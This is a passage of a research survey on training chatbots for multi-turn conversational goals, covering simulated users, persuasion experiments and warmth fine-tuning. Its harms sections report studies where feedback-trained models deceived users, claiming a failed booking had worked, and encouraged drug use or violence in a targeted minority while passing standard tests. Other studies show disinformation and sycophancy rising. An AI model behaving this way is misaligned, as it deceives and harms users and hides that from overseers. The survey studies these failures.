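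Suppose a hiker asks a chatbot for a route and is equally likely to want a gentle walk or a hard climb. If the chatbot recommends a route at once, it will be right half the time. If it asks first, it will be right 90% of the time, but one turn later. A judge scoring the first reply alone might give the recommendation 0.6 and the question 0.2. With a discount factor of 0.9, and a hiker who leaves after a bad recommendation, the expected returns are

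$$\text{recommend: } 0.5 \qquad\qquad \text{ask: } 0 + 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$$

so asking is better. These expected returns are called action values and written $Q(s,a)$. They obey a recurrence,

$$Q(s,a) = r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q(s',a')\right]$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ the action the model takes there. An algorithm can use the recurrence to pass credit for a good ending back to the question that made it possible.

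Whether asking is better also depends on the user. Suppose the hiker always stays after a bad recommendation and explains what was wrong, and the second recommendation is right 90% of the time. Recommending at once is then worth $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.905$, which is more than asking is worth. Recommending at once remains better as long as more than about 77% of hikers would stay and explain. The same reward can therefore train a model either to ask first or to recommend at once, depending on how users behave in training.

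### Learning from imagined conversations

Reinforcement learning needs many conversations, which are slow and expensive to collect from real people. *Context-Aware Language Modeling for Goal-Oriented Dialogue Systems* (Snell, Yang and colleagues, 2022) introduced CALM, an early method that reused recorded flight-booking conversations instead of collecting new ones. It swapped the table of available flights so that a failed booking became a correct one. CALM matched human performance on the task.

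Hong and colleagues did without recordings and had GPT-3.5 write the conversations. Their method has four steps:

1. Given a description of the task, GPT-3.5 lists the kinds of people the agent might meet, such as an indecisive traveller.
2. It writes complete conversations, each for a chosen kind of person and a chosen outcome, success or failure.
3. It revises them. In the first drafts, people often revealed their preferences before the agent had asked anything, so an agent trained on those drafts would not learn to ask. In the revised versions, the preferences come out gradually.
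4. An offline reinforcement learning algorithm, which learns from a fixed set of conversations, estimates the action values $Q$ and the value $V$ of each state. It then adjusts the probabilities of a language model:

$$\hat\pi(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{LM}}(a \mid s)\; e^{\beta\left(\hat Q(s,a) - \hat V(s)\right)}$$

A token becomes more likely if it leads to a better outcome than usual from that point, and $\beta$ controls the size of the change. Unlike plain imitation, this approach can combine a good opening from one conversation with a good recovery from another, even if no single conversation contains both.

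The trained agent was GPT-2, a far smaller model than GPT-3.5. In one task, it taught a concept from reinforcement learning at a level that suited the learner. In the other, it acted as a travel agent and worked out which of 18 activities a customer would enjoy. Twelve people talked to this agent and to GPT-3.5, which had instructions to gather information about the user, and rated both from 1 to 5.

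| | Prompted GPT-3.5 | Trained GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching: accomplished the task | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| Teaching: overall satisfaction | 2.4 | 4.2 |
| Travel: accomplished the task | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Travel: overall satisfaction | 3.5 | 4.1 |

GPT-3.5 tended to ask all its questions at once in a long survey, while the trained agent asked one at a time and built on the answers.

In a larger test with 50 simulated travellers, the trained agent's first recommendation was right 44% of the time, compared with 18% for GPT-3.5. By the end of the conversation, the figures were 86% and 82%, a difference of two travellers. The gap narrowed because the simulated travellers answered so directly that almost any approach eventually led to the right recommendation.

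Hong and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with imitation of the same imagined conversations. In the teaching task, people rated their satisfaction with the reinforcement learning agent at 3.7 and with the imitating agent at 1.8. These ratings come from a few situations chosen because the training data did not cover them, such as a learner who overestimates what they know. The researchers expected the two methods to do about equally well in average cases.

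### Rewarding a reply for what follows it

CollabLLM doesn't need a fixed set of conversations, because it simulates what might happen after each reply. Wu and colleagues call the resulting score a multiturn-aware reward, and compute it as follows:

1. Take a conversation so far, $t^h$, and a candidate reply $m$.
2. Let a user simulator answer the reply, and let the conversation continue for up to $w$ more turns. The simulator is GPT-4o-mini with instructions to play a user who has a goal $g$. The model being trained does not see the goal.
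3. Score the whole conversation.
4. Repeat with other possible continuations $t^f$ and average the scores:

$$\text{MR}(m \mid t^h, g) = \mathbb{E}_{t^f}\left[R^*\!\left(t^h \cup \{m\} \cup t^f \mid g\right)\right]$$

The score $R^*$ has three parts. The first compares the final result with a reference, for example by running tests on a program. The second subtracts up to 1 point for the length of the conversation. The third is an LLM judge's rating, from 0 to 1, of qualities such as how engaging the conversation was. A question can earn a high reward if it leads to a better result, but a pointless question adds length, which reduces the reward.

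They rank several candidate replies by this reward, then fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA. The training method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes the higher-ranked reply in each pair more likely relative to the lower-ranked one. They train first on conversations generated beforehand, then on simulations in which the model itself takes part, so that the rewards reflect its current behaviour. They also train a version with PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm.

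The three tasks were writing a document, writing code and solving hard maths problems, each with a simulated user who revealed the request over several turns. The prompted baseline was the same Llama model with instructions to ask follow-up and clarifying questions.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Prompted to ask | CollabLLM (online DPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: overlap with the target article (BLEU) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
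| Code: passed the tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Maths: correct answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Interactivity out of 100, average of the three tasks | 37 | 47 | 68 |

The paper's reported 18.5% gain in task performance is the average relative improvement over the prompted baseline. The absolute gains are 2 to 4 points, on tasks where the model usually fails. The gain in interactivity is much larger, but the training reward included a judge's rating of engagement, which is close to what the interactivity test measures.

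The best evidence that looking ahead matters comes from an experiment on the document task. Wu and colleagues trained one version on the same kinds of reward but without simulating any future turns, and it did worse than the versions that looked ahead. Simulating two turns gave a good balance between benefit and computation.

A model that learned to ask clarifying questions while coding also asked more of them when answering questions about short texts. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% before training. But it also began asking unnecessary questions, and the share of clear questions it answered directly fell from 90% to 72%.

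In the user study, 201 people recruited online each wrote a document with one of the three assistants, over at least eight turns. CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4% compared with the unprompted model. People were 15.6% faster with CollabLLM than with the prompted baseline, which slowed them down with unnecessary questions. One participant complained that the prompted model "asked me the same questions over and over". CollabLLM had the same problem to a lesser degree, and one user said it had asked for information they had already given. The prompted baseline used a single handwritten prompt, so a better prompt might have narrowed the gap.

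### A small planner for a frozen model

A reward based only on the outcome doesn't constrain how the model achieves it, so training can sacrifice whatever the reward leaves out, which may include accuracy, honesty or even readable English. Researchers have long seen dialogue systems trained with reinforcement learning drift away from human language until their text became unintelligible, a problem known as language degradation. A common remedy is to penalise the model for moving too far from its original behaviour.

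Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Dialogue Action Tokens*, leave the language model's weights alone. They train a small separate network, the planner, which supplies two vectors before each utterance:

1. The frozen model reads the conversation, and its last-layer activation at the last token serves as a summary.
2. The planner turns the summary into an action, a list of 64 numbers.
3. A fixed matrix $W$ expands the action into two vectors, each the size of a token's embedding (the list of numbers that the model looks up for a token).
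4. The model writes its reply with these two vectors placed in front of the conversation.

If $e$ is the sequence of embeddings for the conversation, $g_\theta$ extracts the summary and $\pi_\phi$ is the planner, the reply $q$ comes from

$$q \sim f_\theta\!\left(\,\cdot \mid \pi_\phi(g_\theta(e))\,W \,\Vert\, e\right)$$

where $f_\theta$ is the frozen model and $\Vert$ means placing one sequence in front of another. The two vectors don't have to match any real words, though they enter the model where a prompt would.

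Freezing the model should limit degradation of its language because every word still comes from its original weights. The planner can push the model towards different ways of talking, but can't teach it a private language. But in preliminary tests, Li and colleagues found that using more than two vectors could make the language worse.

Using 64 numbers also makes learning easier. Two full embeddings in Llama-2-7B-chat contain 8,192 numbers, and the set of possible sentences is far larger still. Standard algorithms for tasks such as controlling a robot's joints can search a space of 64 continuous numbers.

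Training has two stages. An untrained planner would put meaningless vectors in front of every conversation, so the first stage, self-cloning, trains it to produce vectors that don't make the model's replies worse. Li and colleagues record conversations by the unsteered model, then train the planner and $W$ to make those replies as likely as possible. Afterwards, the model scores the same as it did unsteered. This works only when the vectors come first. When they were placed between the scene description and the dialogue, the score fell by about half.

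The second stage fixes $W$ and trains only the planner. The researchers generate 10,000 conversations of three rounds each, adding random noise to the planner's actions to try out alternatives. They then train the planner with an algorithm called TD3+BC. One network, the critic, learns from these conversations to estimate the action value $Q$ using the recurrence given earlier. Training shifts the planner's 64 numbers in the direction that the critic predicts will raise the return. "BC" stands for behaviour cloning, a term that keeps the planner's actions close to those in the recorded data, because the critic's estimates are unreliable elsewhere. Once the conversations are collected, training takes less than 10 minutes on one GPU.

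They tested the method on Sotopia, a set of 450 social scenarios such as negotiating, persuading and collaborating. Two models play characters with their own goals and secrets, and GPT-4 scores the conversation on seven measures, including whether the character reached its goal and whether it preserved the relationship. In the first column of results, the partner is an unsteered Llama-2-7B-chat.

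| | With Llama-2-7B-chat | With Llama-3-8B-instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat, unsteered | 3.24 ± 0.14 | 3.25 ± 0.14 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat with the planner | 3.59 ± 0.13 | 3.73 ± 0.14 |
| GPT-4 | 3.53 ± 0.14 | 3.65 ± 0.12 |

The ranges are 68% confidence intervals, about half as wide as the usual 95% ones. The planner probably helps, since the gain appears with both partners, including one not used in training. The paper also claims that the planner surpasses GPT-4, but its leads of 0.06 and 0.08 are well within the noise. All the scores come from AI characters and an AI judge, and Li and colleagues say that further testing is needed to draw conclusions about conversations with people.

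### Credit for individual turns

Much of the 2026 work trains the model's weights with GRPO, the group-based form of reinforcement learning that GEPA's authors used for comparison. In the conversational version, the model has several complete conversations with a simulated user about the same task. Conversation $i$ gets a reward $R_i$, and training uses its advantage over the group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

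Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the group's average and standard deviation, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If two of four conversations succeed, the successful ones have advantages of about $+1$ and the failed ones about $-1$. Training makes the model's tokens in the successful conversations more likely and those in the failed ones less likely. If all four succeed or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the reward contributes nothing to the update.

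The weakness of this method is that it gives every turn in a conversation the same credit. *Not Every User Says It All* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a successful conversation in which one turn asks for a missing date and another repeats a failed search. Training rewards both turns equally.

Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, look for extra information in the user's next message. If the user confirms something or supplies a detail the agent asked for, the preceding turn gets $+1$. It gets $-1$ if the user asks for clarification, challenges the solution or changes their mind, and 0 if the user is vague. They compare these marks across conversations at the same turn and add the result, $A^{\text{p}}$, to the ordinary advantage:

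$$A_{i,t} = A_i + \lambda A^{\text{p}}_{i,t}$$

The weight $\lambda$ is at most 0.5, so that finishing the task matters more than pleasing the user along the way. The marks are imperfect, since a user may change their mind through no fault of the agent. They come from a private label that the simulator writes with each message. Real users don't provide this label, but the agent needs the marks only in training.

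Zhao and colleagues tested the method on the τ-bench family, in which an agent handles customer-service requests with software tools and a program checks the final state of the database. Average success over nine sets of tasks rose from 34.7% with plain GRPO to 40.6% in an 8-billion-parameter model, and from 42.5% to 52.7% in a 14-billion-parameter one. Two sets of telecom tasks account for nearly all of the improvement in the larger model and about two-thirds in the smaller one. The reinforcement learning data included no telecom tasks, so this is an impressive case of transfer, but it isn't evidence of a general improvement.

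Bao and colleagues instead compare turns in which the agent was in the same situation. Before each action, the agent writes a hidden note listing what the task needs, what is still missing and what its recent searches returned. Suppose two conversations both reach a point where the agent knows the area for a restaurant booking but not the date. In one it asks for the date and later succeeds, and in the other it searches anyway and fails. Comparing these two turns gives the question credit of its own. Leaving out a limit on its size, the adjustment is

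$$A_{i,t} = A_i + \frac{G_{i,t} - \bar G}{\sigma + \epsilon}, \qquad G_{i,t} = \gamma^{T_i - t} R_i$$

where $T_i$ is the conversation's last turn and $\bar G$ is the average discounted return of the turns with matching notes.

In one study, researchers imitated users who leave things out by giving each sentence of a simulated user's replies a probability of up to 40% of being replaced with a marker meaning that it was inaudible. At the 40% setting, a 4-billion-parameter agent trained with ordinary simulated users dropped from 53.9% to 41.2% success on customer-service tasks. Training with the same poor communicators using plain GRPO gave 39.2%, which was no better. Telling an agent in its prompt that replies might be incomplete made it ask questions five times as often after a lost sentence, but success hardly changed.

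Assigning credit to individual turns raised success on a set of booking tasks with these users from 72.0% to 76.8% in a 2-billion-parameter model and from 74.8% to 81.5% in a 4-billion-parameter model, though the larger model's figures come from single runs. Writing the notes was not enough by itself, since plain GRPO with the same notes and the same preliminary training reached only 60.1% in the smaller model.

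### When the simulated user is too helpful

Most simulated users are chat models instructed to play a person. Their developers trained them to be clear and cooperative, which real customers often aren't. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* by having 451 people do the same 165 τ-bench tasks as 31 simulators, with the same agent. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. People were polite in 15% of their messages, and GPT-4o in 49%. Simulators also tended to give their name, email address and order number all at once, whereas a person might just say they need help with a return.

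This makes the agent's job easier. The agent succeeded with 63.6% of the people, but it did better with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports a wider gap for newer simulators, with 82.4% to 84.4% against 63.6% for people. However, its human figure is identical to that of Zhou and colleagues, who used an older agent. If *MIMESIS* reused that figure, part of the wider gap comes from its better agent.

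Such users inflate test scores, and training on them can also teach an agent the wrong habits. If the user always gives the order number unasked, the agent has no incentive to learn to ask for it. In the hiking example, if the simulator corrects every bad recommendation, the agent's best policy is to guess, even if most real hikers would give up.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested how the choice of simulated user affects the trained assistant. They trained copies of one 3-billion-parameter assistant with GRPO and changed only the simulated user. One simulator was a chat model playing a person. The other was the same chat model, fine-tuned on the human side of real chatbot conversations. They had 283 people compare the assistants side by side on writing tasks. The assistant trained with the role-playing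 model won 51% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, no detectable improvement. The one trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58%.

Scores from the training judges would have hidden this failure, as long as the researchers tested each assistant only with the simulator it had trained with:

| Judges' score out of 100 | Untrained assistant | Trained with role-player | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
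|---|---|---|---|
| Tested with role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Tested with fine-tuned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |

Both training methods look equally good when the assistants are tested with the role-player. When they are tested with the more realistic user, the assistant trained on the role-player falls almost 10 points behind, and in a similar comparison the gap grew as the conversation went on. Giving the role-player real opening messages and a range of personalities helped, but didn't close the gap on a benchmark built from real conversations. A larger role-playing model gave no significant gain, but a larger fine-tuned simulator produced a better assistant.

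These results contrast with those of CollabLLM, which also used a role-playing simulator but still pleased its human users. This may be because CollabLLM's reward compared the final result with a reference, whereas Suh and colleagues relied on LLM judges alone. CollabLLM's simulator was also instructed to imitate typical user behaviour. Nobody has yet varied these choices one at a time, so this explanation is a guess.

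Simulators fine-tuned on human messages sound more natural but often lose track of a complicated request. On τ-bench, Zhou and colleagues found that four specialised simulators resembled people no more closely overall than the best general models did, and one of them sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer-service agent. This is consistent with the findings of Suh and colleagues, who studied open-ended conversation, where a simulator has fewer details to get right.

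Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, reward a simulator for conveying every part of the user's request and for fooling a second network trained to distinguish its messages from real ones. When the second network was fixed, the simulator learned within 75 steps to fool it by writing longer messages in fewer turns, so they retrain that network every 25 steps. 46.2% of the simulator's conversations were both natural and faithful to the request, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator. They define "natural" fairly generously, since a conversation counts if it fools any one of three detectors.

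Phan and colleagues train their user simulator on human conversations in which people also reported what they were thinking, and then on 13 difficult behaviours, such as changing the requirements halfway through or not answering a clarifying question. They used the simulator to train agents on a range of interactive tasks, then tested the agents with nine other simulators. These agents scored 29.5 on average, compared with 26.1 for agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user, and scored higher with all nine simulators. Turning the private thoughts the simulator generates into coaching notes on each of the agent's replies raised the average to 31.1. The gains were consistent, but all nine test users were simulated.

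Even with a realistic simulated user, training needs a sensible reward. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, τ-bench's database check often disagreed with people, who considered 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures successful. They considered 33% of those it marked as successes failures or only partly successful. An LLM standing in for the user doesn't solve the problem, because GPT-5.1 rated the agent as much more human-like than people did. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* takes the reward from the simulator itself.

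## Does training for a conversational goal beat prompting for it, and at what cost?

The evidence doesn't show that training for a conversational goal reliably beats a good prompt. In CollabLLM, training beat a single handwritten prompt, but on non-conversational tasks, optimised prompts often did better than reinforcement learning. In the largest experiment that used both methods for the same goal, political persuasion, a prompt to use facts and evidence increased persuasion about as much as a trained reward model did on open models. The reward model added far less on commercial models. Both methods also made the models' claims less accurate.

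### Prompts, fine-tuning and reply selection

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political positions. Each person rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, discussed it for two to ten turns with a model instructed to argue for it, and then rated their agreement again. The persuasive effect is the difference in average final rating between these people and a control group that had no such conversation. People could leave after two turns without losing their fee, but they stayed for seven on average.

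Each model received one of eight prompts at random. The basic prompt told it only to be as persuasive as possible, while most of the others added a strategy, such as telling stories or appealing to the person's moral values. The most effective prompt, which told the model to present plenty of facts and evidence, moved opinion by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for the basic prompt. Moral reframing and listening at length before arguing, two strategies with good support in psychology, did worse than the basic prompt. A developer who tried only one plausible prompt could easily have underestimated how persuasive prompting can make a model.

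Hackenburg and colleagues also tried two ways of learning from past conversations, using the 8-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. One was ordinary fine-tuning on about 9,000 of the most persuasive dialogues from the first experiment. The other used a reward model, a copy of GPT-4o fine-tuned on 56,283 conversations to predict how far the person's opinion would move. At each turn the language model wrote $K$ candidate replies, at least 12, and the software sent the one with the highest prediction:

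$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in \{a_1,\ldots,a_K\}} \hat R(s, a)$$

Here $s$ is the conversation so far. Much like the action value $Q$ in reinforcement learning, $\hat R$ estimates from an unfinished conversation how it will turn out. But it only selects replies and doesn't change the weights of the model that writes them, so it can be used with commercial models whose weights only the company can change. The drawback is that the model never gets better at writing persuasive replies, so it has to write a dozen for every one it sends.

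Hackenburg and colleagues found that using a reward model to select replies raised the persuasive effect of open models by 2.32 points, from a baseline of 7.3. The smaller Llama model rose from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Fine-tuning on successful dialogues added 0.26 points, too little to distinguish from zero. On commercial models, selecting replies added an average of only 0.63 points to a baseline of 9.8, perhaps because those models write more uniform replies, which gives the reward model less variety to choose from. The reward model also chose only among replies to the same prompt, so choosing across prompts might work better.

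The best prompt and the reward model each gained about 2.3 points, but the gains aren't strictly comparable because the prompt's is an average over all the models and the reward model's covers only the two Llamas. The prompt takes much less work, since it is only a few sentences long, while the reward model needed tens of thousands of recorded conversations.

This study didn't include training a model's weights with reinforcement learning, which might have done better. Further training may matter a great deal, since the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, a bigger gain than the best prompt or the reward model gave. The two versions are probably the same size, so OpenAI's later training is the likely cause, but the company hasn't published what that training rewarded.

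### Why accuracy fell

A language model with web search rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims from the conversations. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive mostly lowered that share.

| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on share of accurate claims (points) |
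|---|---|---|
| Prompt asking for facts and evidence | +2.29 over the basic prompt, all models | −10 to −16 against other prompts, in GPT-4.5 and the newer GPT-4o |
| Selecting replies, Llama models | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive dialogues, Llama models | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| Newer GPT-4o instead of older | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Telling the largest Llama to make facts up | −0.73 (not significant) | −2.51 |

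One explanation is that making more claims increases both persuasion and inaccuracy. Someone who hears 25 claims is more likely to hear a convincing one than someone who hears five, and a model that has to keep producing claims may run out of ones it has good evidence for. The results across prompts fit this explanation well. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when prompted to use facts and evidence, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts. Across prompts, each extra claim was associated with a 0.30-point gain in persuasion.

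False claims don't seem to be more persuasive than true ones. The last row of the table suggests this, but it was a weak test because the instruction to make facts up barely changed how many claims were false. Better evidence is that conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims.

The number of claims explains less of the gain from the reward model, which added only 1.15 claims per conversation on the Llama models. At 0.30 points each, those claims account for about 0.35 of the 2.32-point gain, so the reward model probably also selected better arguments, or better moments to make them. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the number of claims explains 44% of the variation in persuasion across all their conditions, and 75% among commercial models.

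Among open models given the same general chat training, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. But accuracy was much lower when the researchers tried to maximize persuasion. In the conditions they predicted would be most persuasive, models moved opinion by 15.9 points and 29.7% of their claims were inaccurate, compared with 9.4 points and 16.0% on average.

### Prompted models against expert humans

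Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, used no persuasion training. They gave newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the prompt that had worked best in the earlier study and had them compete with people. The 56 elite debaters included four world champions, had about eight hours of paid research time, and could win up to £1,000. The models still moved opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and any benefit from training would now have to be in addition to that.

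The study also tests the claims explanation more directly. In one condition, the models had to match the debaters' message length and reply time, sending about 50 words after about 90 seconds instead of their usual almost 300 words in under a second. Claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points. The models were then about as persuasive as debaters who had spent another eight hours practising against the AI and studying their own transcripts.

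Short, slow messages differ from long, fast ones in more ways than the claims they make. But the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, and after adjusting for the number of claims, no clear difference in persuasiveness remained between AI and humans.

Listeners were bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with the listener's sense that their partner had made things up. A reward based on listeners' reactions therefore does little to make a model accurate. Accuracy varied a lot between models, though, and some were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, so a model can make many claims without being unusually inaccurate.

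The best prompt depends on the goal. Earlier work found that information-heavy conversations were less effective at getting people to act. For a test of real donations, the researchers therefore told Claude Opus 4.6 to explain what a gift to Save the Children would achieve. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control group, people who talked to the model gave 21 pence more, and people who talked to professional canvassers gave about 7 pence more.

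Most of these effects faded. The models' effect on opinion dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months, and their effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. The reward model in the 2025 experiments was trained on opinions recorded straight after the conversation, so training rewarded a change that mostly doesn't last.

### Harmful behaviour that nobody asked for

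Models in the persuasion studies were told to persuade, but training on people's reactions can also produce manipulation and deception that nobody asked for. Most of the evidence for this comes from rewards for one or two replies.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, come closest to rewarding whole conversations. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, over several rounds of chatting and retraining. They rewarded a single reply in two of their four tasks, therapy-style chats and political questions. The other two, booking tickets and advising someone who is considering something harmful, run for two turns.

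In the therapy chats, the model learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who wanted approval. In the booking task, the tool always failed, and the model learned to say it had worked, since the user couldn't see the error. The advice task shows the effect of delayed reward most clearly. Simulated users who went ahead with the harmful action had a good experience and gave better ratings afterwards, so the model learned to leave out the risks and make users more likely to go ahead. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this feedback is unrealistic. The result shows that a model can learn to influence what users do to get better ratings later, but not how often real users would reward it for doing so.

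Training may teach a model to behave harmfully even if only a small minority of users reward it. When only 2% of the simulated therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and gave harmful encouragement only to them. It scored the same as the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer who relied on those tests, or on average ratings, would have missed the problem.

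The researchers tried two fixes:

- **Mixing in safety data.** Even when 75% of the training data came from safety datasets, harmful behaviour fell only a little. Scores on the standard tests improved, which made the model look safer than it was.
- **Filtering the training data.** GPT-4o-mini read each conversation and removed harmful ones before training. This often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about the booking and began talking users out of making one.

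Rewarding conversations of up to ten steps made training unstable, and the resulting models were not significantly more harmful than those trained on one or two steps. This is stronger evidence about the training method than about the danger, and better methods for long conversations have appeared since. In deployment, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy.

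In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) rewarded single messages. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. An audience of 20 simulated people chose between two versions of each, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the version the audience preferred. In some runs, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

After training, disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose by 188.6%, from 1.7% of posts to 4.8%, while the trained model beat the original in 57.5% of contests. Harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and behaviour, even though the models were told to stay truthful. The exception was Llama's social media posts, where disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5% as the posts became more popular. In sales, one version of Qwen misrepresented products more often but won almost no extra customers.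 Harmful content therefore often increases when a model becomes more successful, but either can happen without the other.

These results seem to conflict with the table above, where fine-tuning on persuasive dialogues made Llama more accurate. The source of the training examples may explain the difference. El and Zou trained each model on its own winning messages, which could amplify its exaggerations. The dialogues in the persuasion study probably came largely from GPT-4o, a stronger model, so the Llama models may have picked up some of its accuracy without its persuasiveness.

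### Training for warmth

Training can reduce accuracy even when it uses no reward or audience and doesn't depend on how conversations turn out. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026, first released in 2025), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations to be warmer without changing the content, then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies. Developers often want chatbots to be warm, and the study compares fine-tuning with prompting for this trait.

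Warmth training made wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more likely on questions about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. When the user stated a wrong belief, the increase was 11 points. General ability barely changed, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The models refused harmful requests about as often as before.

The warmth itself, rather than fine-tuning in general, is probably responsible for the damage. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style, error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. Most of the effect also remained after the researchers adjusted for the warm replies being shorter.

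Ibrahim and colleagues then put the same warmth instructions in a system prompt. Accuracy fell again, but the drop was smaller and less consistent than with fine-tuning. One model still lost up to 14 points when the user stated a wrong belief. The drop could be smaller because the prompt made the models less warm than fine-tuning did, so the comparison doesn't prove that prompting gives the same warmth with less loss of accuracy. The researchers suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of people who disagree kindly, such as skilled therapists, but they haven't tested either.

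### Treating conversation as tool use

A developer may be able to get some of the benefit of goal-directed training without doing more of it. Companies already train models to pursue goals over many steps with tools such as web search. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked in *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* whether that skill carries over to conversation. Their method, Tool-Mediated Interaction, presents the conversation to the model as a series of tool calls.

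In an ordinary chat with a reasoning model, the software saves what the model said, $a_t$, and what the other person replied, $o_{t+1}$, but discards the model's private reasoning, $r_t$. The context $C$ grows like this:

$$C_{t+1} = C_t \oplus \text{Assistant}(a_t) \oplus \text{User}(o_{t+1})$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means adding to the end. In Tool-Mediated Interaction, the model speaks by calling a tool, the reply comes back as the tool's result, and the reasoning stays in the context:

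$$C_{t+1} = C_t \oplus \text{Assistant}(r_t,\, \text{Call}(a_t)) \oplus \text{ToolResult}(o_{t+1})$$

The weights, goals and permitted actions stay the same. Chen and colleagues tested two models with simulated partners on four tasks: difficult social scenarios from Sotopia, emotional support, persuading someone to donate part of $2, and bargaining as a buyer. The buyer's margin is 0 if the price is halfway between the two sides' targets and 1 if it equals the buyer's target.

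| | Qwen3.8-Flash, ordinary chat with reasoning | Qwen3.8-Flash, tool calls | DeepSeek-v4-Flash, ordinary chat with reasoning | DeepSeek-v4-Flash, tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social goal (0 to 10) | 8.19 | 8.66 | 8.09 | 8.41 |
| Emotional support, overall (0 to 4) | 1.69 | 1.90 | 1.72 | 1.92 |
| Average donation | $0.68 | $0.76 | $0.67 | $0.69 |
| Buyer's margin | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.51 |

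Scores rose on every task for both models, though DeepSeek's 2-cent gain in donations is no larger than the variation between repeated runs. Bargaining improved most: the models opened with lower offers and conceded more afterwards, but still paid less. Both models also used 42.0% to 81.5% fewer reasoning tokens per decision.

The tool format itself must matter, because keeping the reasoning in the context doesn't explain the gains. When Chen and colleagues kept the reasoning in an ordinary chat with Qwen, only the bargaining score rose, to 0.57, and the other three fell slightly. Perhaps, as they suggest, the tool format triggers behavior learned in tool training. Another possibility, which nobody has tested, is that models learn to give text from tools less authority than text from users, so a model may be less likely to try to please a seller whose words arrive as a tool result.

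The method needs no new training, but it depends on the extensive training in tool use that both models had already received. The study didn't compare it with a model trained for conversation. The support replies seemed slightly less human, and the main scores don't measure whether the models persuaded or bargained honestly. In the bargaining task, the seller loses whatever the buyer saves, so a higher score doesn't mean a better conversation for both sides.

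## Do prompts and steering vectors do the same thing inside the model?

System prompts and steering vectors do only partly the same thing inside the model. Both work by changing activations, and a trained set of vectors can reproduce much of what a prompt does to them. But an ordinary steering vector shifts every token's activations by the same amount in the same direction, while a prompt shifts some tokens' activations a lot and others hardly at all. For some instructions, the direction of the shift also varies from token to token.

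### Subtracting the prompt

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measure what a prompt does by running the same text through a model twice. They generate a reply with a steering prompt in place, such as one telling the model to be sycophantic. Then they run the model on the user's question and that same reply without the steering prompt, and subtract. For token $i$ of the reply, the prompt's effect at a given layer is

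$$\Delta_i = h_i^{\text{prompted}} - h_i^{\text{unprompted}}$$

Both runs contain the same reply, so the difference $\Delta_i$ between their activations comes from the prompt and not from a change of wording. Adding $\Delta_i$ to each unprompted activation would give the prompted one, so any prompt is a form of activation steering by definition. But $\Delta_i$ would be an ordinary steering vector only if it had the same direction and length at every token.

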